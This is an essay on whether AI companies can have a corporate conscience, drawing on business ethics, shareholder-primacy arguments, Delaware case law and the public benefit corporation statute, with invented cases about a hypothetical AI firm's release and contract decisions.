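# The corporation with a conscience: mission-driven and capped-profit structures at AI companies

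## What it means for a company to have a conscience

Corporate conscience is a company's settled practice of weighing the interests of those its decisions affect, even when doing so costs it money. Philosophers have argued since at least 1970 over whether a company can have a conscience, and artificial intelligence developers have recently given them new cases to consider. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each have a public purpose, or mission, written into their founding documents, which is roughly that advanced AI should benefit humanity. Neither company could pursue its mission on donations, because the most capable models need computing hardware on a scale that only large investors have been willing to finance. Those investors expect a return, so the people in charge have to serve both the mission and the investors, and a decision that satisfies one may not satisfy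 the other.

### Shareholders, directors and charities

A company is a legal person. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its shareholders can lose only what they invested, and the company can be held criminally liable separately from its owners, directors, officers and employees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains.

In an ordinary for-profit company, shareholders supply money and elect the directors, usually with one vote per share. The board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to the company and its shareholders. Shareholders receive the profit as dividends or as a rise in the price of their shares. Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders.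 The economist Milton Friedman is its best-known advocate.

A charity has no shareholders, and nobody may take its surplus as profit. Its directors owe their loyalty to its charitable purpose, and in many charities they choose their own successors. But a charity can own shares in a for-profit company, and it can also hold the votes that appoint that company's board. A charity or a group of trustees can therefore control a company while receiving little of its profit, and investors with a large claim on the profit may have very little say. Most of the unusual arrangements at AI companies are attempts to separate control from profit.

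### From the person to the company

The classic statement of the idea is "Can a Corporation Have a Conscience?", which Kenneth Goodpaster, a philosopher then at Harvard Business School, and John Matthews published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1982. It starts from a case, described here from a College of Charleston lecturer's outline of the article, *Can a Corporation have a Conscience*. Weston, the chief executive of the Southern Steel Corporation, worked as a private citizen for programmes in black housing, education and small business, and for the desegregation of an all-white police force and local government. The company removed barriers to equal job opportunity in its plants. But Weston refused to use its economic power to press banks, suppliers or local government on civil rights, on the view that a company, unlike a citizen, could not take a side.

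Goodpaster and Matthews think this double standard is a mistake. They claim that companies "should be no more and no less morally responsible" than ordinary persons (quoted in WVU College of Law, *Literature Review Can a Corporation Have a Conscience*, 2013). They do not hold that people have identical duties at work and at home.

Goodpaster and Matthews distinguish three meanings of calling a person "responsible." The person may have caused something, such as a broken window, or may have the duties of a role, such as a parent's or a doctor's. They focus on the third meaning, that others can trust the person's judgement because he or she thinks about those affected before acting. They argue that if groups can set goals and make decisions as people do, we can expect groups to behave like people in other ways too, and so we may hold a company's decisions to the same standard as a responsible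 person's.

Goodpaster called this step the principle of moral projection. A year after the article, in *The Concept of Corporate Responsibility*, he spelled out what it demands and argued that decent managers are not enough. An organisation has more structure than a crowd of passengers on a train. A chief executive's values have to pass through pay incentives, production schedules, regulation and competition before they affect what the company does, and much can be lost in the process. A company can therefore have conscientious people at the top and still lack a conscience. This matters for AI companies because outsiders can easily see a founder's sincerity but can learn rather little about the company from it.

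Goodpaster divides moral responsibility into rationality and respect. Rationality is the pursuit of one's own purposes with careful attention to means, alternatives, consequences and risks. Respect is consideration for the perspectives of other people, treating those affected as ends and not merely as means. Goodpaster pictures someone running across a crowded park who reacts to the people there as if they were rocks or logs. The runner may pick an excellent route but lacks respect for the people in the park.

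Conscience in this sense is a way of making decisions, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular decision is right. A responsible person can think hard about everyone concerned and still get it wrong. Similarly, an AI company may have a conscience even if its product does harm, and a company with a clean record may just have been lucky. Judging whether a company has a conscience requires looking at how it decides.

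Goodpaster breaks that process into four stages and tries them out on the Ford Pinto. In 1978 three girls died in Indiana when a van struck their Pinto from behind and the car exploded. The state prosecuted Ford itself for reckless homicide, with no executive as a defendant, and the jury acquitted. Goodpaster does not reopen the verdict. He asks what the accusation would have meant at each stage:

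- Perception: whether the company gathered information about the fuel tank's dangers, and whether that information reached the people who decided or got lost on the way up.
- Reasoning: whether anyone weighed the danger as a danger to people, and not only as a cost. Ethics codes, board committees and incentives for middle managers can all give such reasons a formal place.
- Coordination: whether the company looked for a design that was safe and could also compete with fuel-efficient imports.
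- Implementation: whether a decision to fix the tank would have led to new tests, recalls and an explanation to the production line.

Goodpaster's account of coordination is a bit too optimistic. He treats a trade-off between safety and profit as something a well-run company avoids by finding an option that serves both. Such an option often exists and is worth looking for, but he admits that the path on which virtue pays "often proves elusive". He offers the least guidance for when a company can't find one, which is also when its mission conflicts with its investors' interests.

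### Why not leave it to the market, the state or the rules of the job?

Goodpaster and Matthews disagree with three groups. Some would leave morality to the "invisible hand" of competition, some would leave it to the hand of government, and some think a manager's job is simply to carry out the organisation's purposes. As the College of Charleston outline shows, Goodpaster and Matthews give both markets and laws a role, and add the "hand of management", by which they mean independent moral judgement inside the company.

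Goodpaster argues against relying on the market to make companies behave well. He grants that a company which ignores product safety or treats its staff with contempt will probably suffer for it, but competition can also discourage good conduct. Companies may not dare to take the larger view for fear that their rivals will not, leaving them with costs they cannot bear. This is a fair objection to trusting the market, but it is also a problem for corporate conscience, since a conscientious company faces the same rivals. Goodpaster and Matthews answer that morality rarely requires self-sacrifice, that earning less than the maximum is different from going out of business, and that companies already give up some profit for stability or job security. Their answer depends largely on the first claim, which may not hold in an industry where a few months' delay can lose customers to a competitor.

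Goodpaster argues against relying on government, saying that law is slow, mostly reacts to harm already done, and encourages people to follow the letter of a rule. He adds that legislatures and agencies are organisations too, so if they are capable of moral responsibility, companies should be as well. This counters the view that organisations are amoral by nature, but it does not show that a company is as well placed as an elected government to judge the public interest. Goodpaster and Matthews reply that nobody needs to win an election to have moral duties. Their reply is convincing when the duty is to avoid selling a dangerous product, but less so when the company would be putting pressure on local government, as in the Southern Steel case.

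A related worry is "moral imperialism", the danger that powerful companies will use their influence to support the wrong cause. The reply, according to WVU College of Law, is that power has effects whether or not anyone uses it on purpose, and that there is more to fear from power without moral reasoning. That is true, but the worry is more serious when the purpose is larger, and acting for humanity is about the largest purpose a company can choose.

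The case for obedience comes from the philosopher John Ladd, who in 1970 compared organisations to machines and argued that an official who lets moral scruples override the organisation's objectives is breaking the basic rules of the job. Goodpaster (2022), in *Times of Insight*, accepts that some organisations work this way but considers it a failure of those organisations, not a necessity. The legal version of the objection is that managers owe shareholders as much profit as possible. Goodpaster and Matthews doubt that shareholders care only about money. They add that loyalty to shareholders would not justify coating a toy in paint likely to give children lead poisoning, even if doing so were legal and profitable. Their most useful reply for an AI company with a written mission is that many companies state a social purpose in their charters, so loyalty to the company includes loyalty to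 that purpose.

A corporate conscience depends on the law leaving managers room to act on it. Goodpaster (2013), in *Tenacity*, concedes that if managers were really legally obliged to maximise profit, asking them to be responsible would make no practical difference, because they would not be free to comply. The public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests, is one attempt to secure that freedom.

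### Is the company to blame, or its people?

People say that Costco treats its employees well or that BP harmed the Gulf of Mexico. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses both examples when it discusses whether such statements are literally about the company or only shorthand for statements about certain individuals. Goodpaster doesn't need the literal reading, because he calls a company responsible by analogy, much as one might call both a person and a diet healthy.

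The philosopher Peter French went further and argued in 1979 that companies are themselves moral agents. In French's scheme, holding someone accountable for an event means saying that they caused it and meant to. A company can meet both conditions because it has what French called a corporate internal decision structure. This includes a chart of positions and levels of authority, like the one described in Youngstown State University lecture notes, and rules that determine when a decision counts as the company's. For example, an engineer may object to a plan, a manager propose a change, a committee amend it and the board vote. The company then acts for its own reasons, which may differ from those of anyone involved.

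Philip Pettit, a later defender of corporate responsibility, stresses that a group's judgement can differ from those of its members. Suppose an AI company has a rule to release a model only if the safeguards work and any remaining misuse would be minor. Three directors vote on each condition separately.

| Director | Do the safeguards work? | Would remaining misuse be minor? | Personally favours release? |
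|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both conditions win a majority, so under the rule the company releases the model, although two of the three directors think it should not. If the release goes badly, it would be odd to call the decision simply the sum of what the directors wanted.

Critics reply that people made all the decisions. Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that a company cannot act at all, because every supposed act of a company consists of things its members do with their own bodies. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), he added that the members always share in causing what a company does, and that a company has intentions only in an "as if" sense. He could easily accept the voting example, since the directors adopted the rule and could have dropped it when they saw the result. According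 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Donaldson objected that companies lack important human capacities, such as the ability to pursue their own happiness, and in 1995 French withdrew the claim that companies are moral persons but kept the claim that they are moral agents. The dispute continues. In *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm base corporate agency on relationships and communication instead of a company's ability to find moral reasons for itself.

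We can judge AI companies largely without settling whether a company itself can be blamed. Velasquez places the blame on directors and managers, but his view gives no reason to ignore the procedures under which they work. Blaming the company does not have to excuse individuals either. In Goodpaster's example of a killing on a street corner, the killer is responsible, but the gang and the conditions of the surrounding drug trade may also be responsible at other levels.

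Ranken makes a more damaging criticism in *Corporations as persons* (1987), arguing that a company, unlike a person, cannot want to become better. The analogy therefore fails to supply a motive, and it distracts from the question of how to motivate people to shape the institutions they work in. Goodpaster comes close to conceding this in later writing, saying that moral projection depends on those who lead for its reality. If so, it matters a great deal who picks the leaders and what those leaders stand to gain.

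### How a conscience fails

In *Conscience and Corporate Culture* (2007), Goodpaster tried to explain why managers miss moral problems that are obvious to everyone else. He coined "teleopathy" to mean the unbalanced pursuit of a goal. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists its symptoms as fixation on the goal, an ability to rationalise that fixation, and a detachment from other people that lets someone pursue the goal regardless of who gets hurt. Companies encourage teleopathy when they enforce set scripts for behaviour, reward short-term thinking, or measure success narrowly by profit, share price or competitive position.

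Goodpaster finds a parallel in fighter pilot training. The US Department of Defense warns of "channelized attention", in which a pilot concentrates on a few signals and misses others that matter as much or more. Goodpaster notes that combat pilots fly in formations of at least two, partly so that someone is watching what the leader isn't.

The goal in this account need not be money, since a public purpose can have the same effect. An AI company may believe that humanity will be safer if it builds the most advanced systems before a more careless rival does. That belief might be correct, but it is also a reason to hurry, and people can use it to excuse almost any shortcut while feeling that they are following their conscience. Having a mission is therefore different from having a conscience, and a company could lose its conscience through devotion to its mission.

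Goodpaster's remedy is for leaders to orient a company towards shared values, build those values into how it works, and sustain them by passing them on to future leaders. He makes the board as responsible as senior managers for sustaining them. He emphasises this last step because, following the nineteenth-century philosopher Josiah Royce, he thinks people momentarily grasp that their neighbour's interests are real, then return to daily business and forget.

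### Three tests for an AI company

From this material one can draw three questions to put to any AI company that claims to act for humanity.

1. Does it consider those affected?
2. Can that consideration change a decision at a cost?
3. Does it survive a change of leaders?

Goodpaster uses "respect" to mean considering those affected, which starts with perception. The company has to find out what its products may do to people, including people who will never be its customers, and report the findings to whoever makes the decisions.

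Whether a company will give up money to do the right thing separates conscience from prudence. Goodpaster remarks that most of us would feel uneasy about someone who behaves honestly because it benefits them, and a company that is careful only when care is profitable invites the same unease. *Corporate Moral Credit*, an article on when companies deserve praise, distinguishes doing the right thing from doing it for the right kind of motive. Outsiders cannot inspect motives, but they can see whether a company gave up money. This evidence is imperfect but hard to fake for long.

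A practice that depends on one chief executive's character belongs to that person, and it becomes the company's when the next chief executive inherits it and cannot easily abandon it.

An invented case shows how the questions apply. Larkfield, an AI company, has a new model ready that would bring in $30 million a month. Its safety staff find that an unskilled user, with a little persistence, can get the model to help break into hospital computer networks. They can fix this in four months. Releasing now would earn $120 million over that time, minus the $10 million that the lawyers expect lawsuits to cost, which leaves $110 million. Waiting would earn nothing. Someone suggests selling a restricted version to vetted customers during the repair, which would bring in $20 million a month, or $80 million in total, with no serious legal risk.

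The restricted version is coordination in Goodpaster's sense, and it reduces the cost of caution from $110 million to $30 million. If Larkfield's directors care only about profit, they will release the full model. If they choose the restricted version to protect patients, they give up $30 million for people who pay them nothing. But if expected lawsuits were $60 million, full release would net only $60 million and the restricted version would be the most profitable choice, so an outsider could learn nothing about the company's conscience from seeing the directors choose it.

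Suppose the chief executive reads the staff's report, thanks them, sets up a committee and releases the full model anyway. Larkfield has considered those affected, at least on paper, but has not changed its decision. Teleopathy might look ordinary to people inside the company. Everyone is working towards a launch date, a rival's model will soon do the same thing, and the hospitals appear in the documents as a category of misuse. One such episode would not prove much, since the staff could be mistaken and a careful board could have good reasons to overrule them. But if the staff's warnings never prevailed when money was at stake, it would be fair to conclude that they could not change the company's decisions in such cases.

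Suppose instead that the chief executive chooses the restricted version, and that investors with most of the votes resent the lost $30 million. At the next election they install new directors, who hire a new chief executive. If the caution was only the old chief executive's personal habit, it ends with the change. A written rule that the safety staff must approve every model before release would last longer, but the new board could repeal it at its first meeting. To survive a board that opposes it, the caution would need to be protected by someone the investors cannot replace, or by a law that binds whichever directors they elect.

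## The case for serving shareholders and leaving the public interest to law

In the hypothetical Larkfield case, the directors gave up $30 million to protect hospitals from the company's own product. Defenders of shareholder primacy doubt that the directors had the right to give up that money.

### Friedman: spending other people's money

Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, starts from the premise that a chief executive works for the owners of the business and has to run it as they wish. The owners usually want to make as much money as possible within the basic rules of society, which for Friedman include both law and "ethical custom."

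An executive who does more for the public than the law or the company's own interests require is spending someone else's money. If a company makes extra cuts to its pollution, for example, the cost falls on shareholders as lower returns, on customers as higher prices or on staff as lower wages. Any of them could have given the money to the same cause themselves. Friedman concludes that the executive is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds.

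Friedman's main objection to executives spending shareholders' money on social goals is political. He argues that taxing and spending are jobs for government, which democracies control through elections, courts and a separation of powers. A socially responsible executive acts alone as legislator, administrator and judge, despite having been chosen by shareholders to run a business. Friedman also doubts that executives would do this well. Someone who knows how to make and sell a product may not know whether holding down its price will reduce inflation or just cause shortages, and can't tell how much cost it would be fair to impose. Shareholders may also fire an executive who tries.

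The doctrine is less clear about Larkfield than it first appears. Many people would say that selling a tool that helps amateurs break into hospital networks violates ordinary decency. If so, "ethical custom" forbids the full release even where no statute does. But Friedman gives no method for determining what custom requires, and a young industry has had little time to develop any. The essay's last sentence also narrows the limits to open and free competition "without deception or fraud". Under that wording, Larkfield could sell the full model as long as it didn't lie about it.

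Friedman also allows exceptions that are important for companies with a written mission. A sole owner who gives up profit is spending his or her own money, and people may set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, in which case its manager should serve that purpose. Someone who buys shares in an AI company after reading that the mission may come before profit has accepted the risk and has little reason to call the lost profit a tax. The taxation argument is therefore much weaker against a company that announced its mission before raising money than against one that adopts social responsibilities afterwards. Friedman's doubts about executives' competence apply to both, as does the point that the public never chose them.

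### Directors follow those who elect and pay them

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, also want directors to concentrate on shareholders, but unlike Friedman they want much more regulation of companies. They call themselves "friends, not foes" of stakeholders, by which they mean everyone a company affects apart from its shareholders. They argue that directors will not look after stakeholders, even if they promise to.

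Pay is part of the reason directors favor shareholders. In 2018 the median outside director of an S&P 500 company received about $105,000 in cash and $167,000 in shares. Bebchuk and Tallarita looked at twenty companies whose chief executives sat on the board of the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives that had promised in 2019 to "deliver value" to all stakeholders. None of the twenty mentioned stakeholders when explaining how it set directors' pay.

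Board elections have a similar effect, because only shareholders vote. Bebchuk and Tallarita cite a study of a 1990 Pennsylvania law that made takeovers harder but let companies opt out. Outside directors who opted out of some or all of its protections were three times as likely to gain another board seat within three years as those who kept them all. Directors who please shareholders seem to do better in their careers.

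Bebchuk and Tallarita examined directors' behavior as well as their incentives. Most American states have constituency statutes, which expressly allow directors to consider stakeholders' interests, for example when selling the company. In more than a hundred sales under these statutes, directors negotiated gains for shareholders and themselves, but generally won nothing for anyone else. This is good evidence about sales, where the sums are large and many of the directors are about to leave, but weaker evidence about everyday decisions, in which treating staff or users well costs less.

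Bebchuk and Tallarita accept that directors often treat people well because it pays, but they regard this as shareholder primacy with a friendlier name. They think promising to serve everyone does harm, because it makes directors less accountable to shareholders, and a public that believes the promise may see less need for protective laws.

Corporate lawyers who advise boards disagreed sharply. Wachtell Lipton's *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020) restates the law firm's view that companies urgently need to abandon shareholder primacy. But Bebchuk and Tallarita observe that when the firm's Martin Lipton co-wrote a memorandum on the legal position, he and his co-authors carefully avoided advising that Delaware directors may benefit stakeholders beyond what is useful to shareholders.

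### What American law requires of an ordinary company

The most famous case is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). The brothers John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the Ford Motor Company, sued for a larger dividend. The company had made about $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held a surplus of nearly $112 million. Henry Ford, who owned 58 per cent, had decided to stop the special dividends, which had come to $41 million since 1911. He planned to double the plant, build a smelter and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The court estimated that the price cut alone would cost at least $48 million in a year. Ford's testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public.

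The judges held that directors must run an ordinary company "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and may choose only the means to that end. The court upheld a large special dividend but refused to block the expansion, saying that "judges are not business experts". It also left wages, working hours and prices to the directors. Ford could therefore go on with most of his plan once the company had paid the dividend.

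Henry Ford may not have been as generous as he sounded. Roe (2021) points out in *Dodge v. Ford* that the company made nearly all the popularly priced cars in the country, that a radical union was trying to recruit its workers, and that it needed their cooperation to keep its monopoly. On this reading, Ford doubled wages to five dollars a day in 1914 to prevent unrest on the assembly line, and he expanded the plant to protect the monopoly. He had a good defence based on profit, but using it in court would have offended his workers and customers.

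Legal historians also dispute how strongly *Dodge v. Ford* supports shareholder primacy. Rhee (2023), in *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy*, dismisses as "mythmaking" the claim that shareholder primacy has always guided modern corporate law. Delaware law matters more than Michigan law for large companies today, since about 70 per cent of the American companies that signed the Business Roundtable's pledge are incorporated in Delaware.

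Delaware's bluntest statement on the subject arose from a fight over Craigslist, a classified advertising website that gives most of its service away. According to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a law firm's summary of the 2010 judgment, eBay bought 28.4 per cent of the company in 2004. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster held the rest. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men took three steps in January 2008:

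- They staggered the board elections, so that eBay could no longer elect a director by itself.
- They issued new shares to themselves, which cut eBay's stake to 24.9 per cent.
- They adopted a poison pill, a plan that lets existing shareholders buy new shares almost for nothing if someone acquires more than a set amount, which makes a takeover ruinously expensive.

Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster defended Craigslist's poison pill as a way to protect the company's culture of public service after their deaths, when eBay might buy control from their heirs and start charging for more of the site.

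Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware courts let the staggered board stand but struck down the pill and the share issue. He admired Newmark and Buckmaster's wish to serve communities, but said that because they had chosen a for-profit form and accepted millions of dollars from eBay, they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He added that nobody could have objected if the two men had been the only shareholders affected, which is close to Friedman's exception for people spending their own money. As majority owners, they could still keep most of the site free while they held control, but they could not use a poison pill to bind their successors.

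### How much room this leaves for conscience

The business judgment rule usually protects directors from this kind of scrutiny. A court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that most of the directors stood to gain personally. Otherwise the court will accept any decision that has a rational business purpose. Chandler's examples included charitable gifts, better pay for staff and promoting a particular culture, provided the directors could rationally expect shareholders to benefit eventually.

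Larkfield's directors could therefore choose the restricted model with little legal risk. They would only need to record that an attack on a hospital would scare off customers and attract regulators, and no court would check whether those losses really came to $30 million. If they recorded instead that shareholders would gain nothing and that they were acting purely for the patients, a shareholder would have a case against them. Because the law gives directors a reason to present acts of conscience as business decisions, board minutes are poor evidence of whether a company has a conscience. Public statements can mislead in the other direction, since Ford, if Roe is right, gave a moral reason for a decision made out of business prudence.

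Directors have less discretion when control of the company is at stake. If they defend against a takeover, they must show a Delaware court that they faced a real threat and responded reasonably, a test the Craigslist directors failed. Once they have decided to sell the company, the 1986 *Revlon* case requires them to seek the highest price for shareholders. They can no longer defend kindness to staff or users as a long-term investment, because shareholders who take cash and leave won't receive any later benefit.

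### The sale of Twitter

*How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) examines whose interests Twitter's directors and top executives bargained for when they sold the company to Elon Musk in 2022. Musk began buying shares in January and offered to buy the whole company in April. The board adopted a poison pill, which gave it the power to refuse him, and then agreed terms on 25 April. When technology shares fell over the following weeks, Musk tried to back out. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, and in October he paid the full price. The other shareholders received over $10 billion more than their shares had been worth before the deal, an average premium of 38 per cent.

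Twitter had spent years promising to look after its employees and to uphold a mission and a set of core values. Bebchuk and colleagues found that its leaders obtained nothing for the employees or the mission when they sold the company to Elon Musk. They did not negotiate even an informal pledge to keep those commitments, and they apparently never asked what Musk planned to do with the staff, many of whom soon lost their jobs. Two per cent of the shareholders' premium would have provided $200 million for them.

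Some readers blamed the law more than the directors. A commentator on the legal news site JD Supra found the outcome unsurprising because Delaware limits how far directors may consider stakeholders. Hinks (2023), in *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale 'overstated'*, reports similar reactions from academics and other experts, who argued that stakeholders will always come second while the law puts shareholders first. Bebchuk and colleagues answer that *Revlon* did not force the board to sell. Before signing, the board could have kept its poison pill in place and insisted on terms for the staff, and no rival bidder was offering close to Musk's price.

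If the law stopped Twitter's directors from protecting the company's mission, a different legal form might free directors of AI companies to protect theirs, but it would not help if the obstacle was directors' pay and the shareholders who elect them. Company sales under constituency statutes offer a partial test. Those statutes give directors a permission to consider stakeholders that Delaware withholds, yet directors still bargained for shareholders and themselves. That favours the incentive explanation, although permission to consider stakeholders is weaker than a duty to do so.

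### Alphabet and DeepMind

Alphabet, Google's parent, is an ordinary for-profit company that develops some of the most capable AI models. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, included the motto "Don't be evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 initial public offering. They told investors that Google would do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains", and that this would benefit shareholders in the long term. The business judgment rule easily covers such a promise because it includes a benefit to shareholders. Investors also had fair warning, which partly answers Friedman's complaint.

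Page and Brin kept control through shares with ten votes each, so the promise depended largely on them and the managers they backed. Google later made two changes without needing any outsider's consent. In 2018 it removed the motto from the opening of its code of conduct but kept it in the closing line, and in February 2025 it dropped the ban on weapons work from the AI principles it had published in 2018.

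The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had spent years seeking a legal structure like those that nonprofit groups use. They thought that a single company should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google did not agree to such a structure, and DeepMind's managers told staff that spring that the talks were over. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind. The combined group's stated mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but no special legal structure backs that mission, and Alphabet's directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

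A defender of shareholder primacy would think Google was right to refuse DeepMind independence. Google had bought the laboratory and covered years of heavy losses with its shareholders' money, and independence would have given control to people those shareholders could not remove. The founders' best chance to insist on independence was before they sold, as it was for Twitter's board.

Google DeepMind's leaders may still act on conscience without a special corporate structure. In 2021 DeepMind made its AlphaFold system's predictions of the shapes of hundreds of thousands of proteins freely available. Its leaders may have done so out of concern for science and medicine, or because they thought it would help recruitment and reputation, and under the business judgment rule the directors of Alphabet, its parent company, do not have to say which.

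### If the law arrives too late

Leaving the public interest to law works only if laws are passed in time, and with AI they may not be. A developer may be the only one who knows what its new model can do. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, nobody can recall the copies. If legislators then act only after a disaster, there may be little they can still fix.

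Friedman considered a milder version of this objection, that problems such as pollution are too urgent to wait for politics. He replied that people who argue this way have failed to persuade most of their fellow citizens and want to get undemocratically what they could not get democratically. This is a fair reply to an executive pursuing a cause that voters have considered and rejected, but it doesn't work for a danger that voters have never heard of because a company's staff discovered it last month.

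Bebchuk and Tallarita faced the objection over climate change, when more than seventy academics called for urgent reform of corporate governance. They answered that urgency is a reason to focus entirely on legislation, because reforms inside companies will not work and will distract from laws that would. But climate change builds up over decades, so even a late law prevents some of the harm, and that may not be true of AI. Companies that serve only their shareholders also have reason to lobby against laws that would cost them money. Bebchuk and Tallarita note that managers lobbied for the constituency statutes to protect themselves from takeovers, which suggests that the law is less independent of companies than their case for relying on it requires.

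A better reply is that a few directors, whom the public did not choose and cannot remove, would instead decide which risks everyone else should run. They could be too cautious as well as too reckless. If they held back a system that would have helped doctors detect cancers, the patients who missed out might never learn of it.

This reply is strongest against directors who want to decide how society should share the gains from AI, or what people should be allowed to read. It is much weaker against Larkfield's directors, who held back a dangerous product for four months. Unaccountable judgement is easier to accept when others can still reverse its results, and legislators could have reversed the delay but not a full release.

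Still, directors may not hold back just because they ought to. If Bebchuk and Tallarita are right about incentives, directors whom shareholders elect and pay will release the model when the profit is large enough, however far the law lags behind. They considered rewarding directors differently and giving other groups a say in electing them, but concluded that both reforms would be hard to design and very costly. They were also sceptical of simply writing a public purpose into a company's governing documents, because shareholders would still elect the board.

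## The case for the public benefit corporation

A constituency statute allows directors to consider people other than shareholders, while the public benefit corporation (PBC) form requires them to. Supporters of the PBC think it combines the advantages of an ordinary company and a charity. A charity's directors can put its purpose first, but it has no shares to sell. A PBC can sell shares like an ordinary company, and its directors can say openly that they gave up profit for someone else's benefit. An ordinary company's directors may have to justify such a decision as good for shareholders.

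*Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026) describes the form as an attempt to escape the legal and business pressures on companies to serve only shareholders. B Lab, a nonprofit that also certifies companies' social and environmental record, drafted a model law and lobbied for it. Maryland passed the first version in 2010, and Delaware's took effect in 2013. By the end of 2023, forty-two states and the District of Columbia had such a law (Dammann, 2024, *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*). A "benefit corporation" under B Lab's model must pursue a general public benefit (Brakman Reiser, 2026, *A Tall Order*), whereas Delaware's PBC must name a specific one.

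Directors may not need the public benefit form to give them permission to help others. Dammann notes that scholars disagree about whether Delaware law imposes shareholder primacy at all. Even if it does, the business judgment rule usually protects a board that gives a business reason for helping others. In ordinary decisions, then, the form mainly lets directors be honest about their reasons. That could still matter inside a company, because staff who discover a danger to the public can describe it as one without first having to turn it into a forecast of lost sales. *A Strong First Step* (2026) similarly argues that boards that take the duty seriously will weigh all the costs and benefits of a decision, not just its effect on profit.

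Investors have been willing to fund PBCs. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) examined 295 Delaware PBCs that took outside investment between 2013 and 2019. Venture capital funds had put more than $2.5 billion into them, and leading mainstream funds were among the investors. But Dorff and colleagues suggest that PBC status may have been a secondary factor in the funds' decisions. Investors may have accepted the form because they expected it to cost them little.

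### What the Delaware statute requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules in eight short sections, 361 to 368. Under section 361, ordinary company law applies to a public benefit corporation except where the other sections change it. None of them changes who elects the directors, so shareholders still do.

Section 362 requires the charter to name at least one public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than shareholders. The effect may be artistic, religious, medical, scientific or technological, among other things, so almost any business could probably name one. Section 364 requires the company to state its status conspicuously on its share certificates. This gives buyers fair warning, which weakens Friedman's complaint. Section 363 forbids a nonprofit corporation without shares from merging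 with a PBC, which blocks one way a charity's assets could pass to shareholders.

Section 365 requires directors to balance the financial interests of shareholders, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. It does not rank these interests or set a minimum for any of them, so a board that gives profit a lot of weight and the other interests a little can still claim to have balanced them.

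Courts will rarely question how directors strike this balance. A director who is well informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the duty unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Under the same section, owning shares does not by itself create a conflict, so a director with $5 million in company stock normally counts as disinterested when weighing the share price against public safety. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, which makes it easier for the company to shield that director from personal liability.

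Directors owe no duty to the public under these provisions. Dammann gives the example of a PBC whose charter promises to support economic development in a particular city. If the company does nothing for the city, the city cannot sue. Under Section 367, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balancing duty.

Section 366 requires a report to shareholders at least every two years. It must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board chooses the objectives and standards and makes the assessment itself. The company need not publish the report or have anyone check it unless the charter or bylaws require it. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status*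 (2020) presents these lighter rules as an attraction for companies. Section 368 leaves the law for ordinary companies unchanged.

### Easier to enter and easier to leave

When Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, an ordinary company needed the approval of 90 per cent of its shares to become one. Legislators cut this to two thirds in 2015. In July 2020 they removed the special threshold for both becoming a PBC and ceasing to be one, as Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) reports. Either change now needs only a board resolution and a simple majority of the shares, unless the company's charter requires more.

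The 2020 amendments also abolished the special appraisal rights that came with a conversion. Appraisal lets shareholders who object to a change require the company to buy their shares at a value set by a court. A company with many objectors could face a large bill, and JD Supra suggests this risk had deterred some conversions.

Easier entry could bring in large listed companies that would never have won 90 per cent approval, but a commitment is worth less if it is easier to drop. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020), in *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, object that a bare majority of shareholders can now abandon the purpose at the expense of the other shareholders and of anyone who dealt with the company because of that purpose. For example, an engineer who accepted a lower salary because of the company's mission has no vote when shareholders remove it.

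### One contract under two charters

A foreign interior ministry offers Larkfield, the invented AI company from earlier, $90 million over three years for a system that reads citizens' messages and identifies likely protest organisers. Larkfield's lawyers think the contract is legal. Its safety staff expect the ministry to jail many of the people the system identifies. The directors have no personal stake in the deal, and they want to refuse.

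| | Ordinary Delaware charter | PBC charter |
|---|---|---|
| The law permits | Refusing because it should help shareholders in the end, or accepting | Refusing for the protesters' sake at shareholders' expense, or accepting after weighing the harm |
| The law requires | An informed, good-faith decision in shareholders' interests | An informed decision that balances shareholders, the people affected and the stated benefit |
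| The law forbids | Refusing purely for the protesters' sake, with no expected gain for shareholders | Leaving any of the three interests out of the balance, or deciding as no sensible person would |

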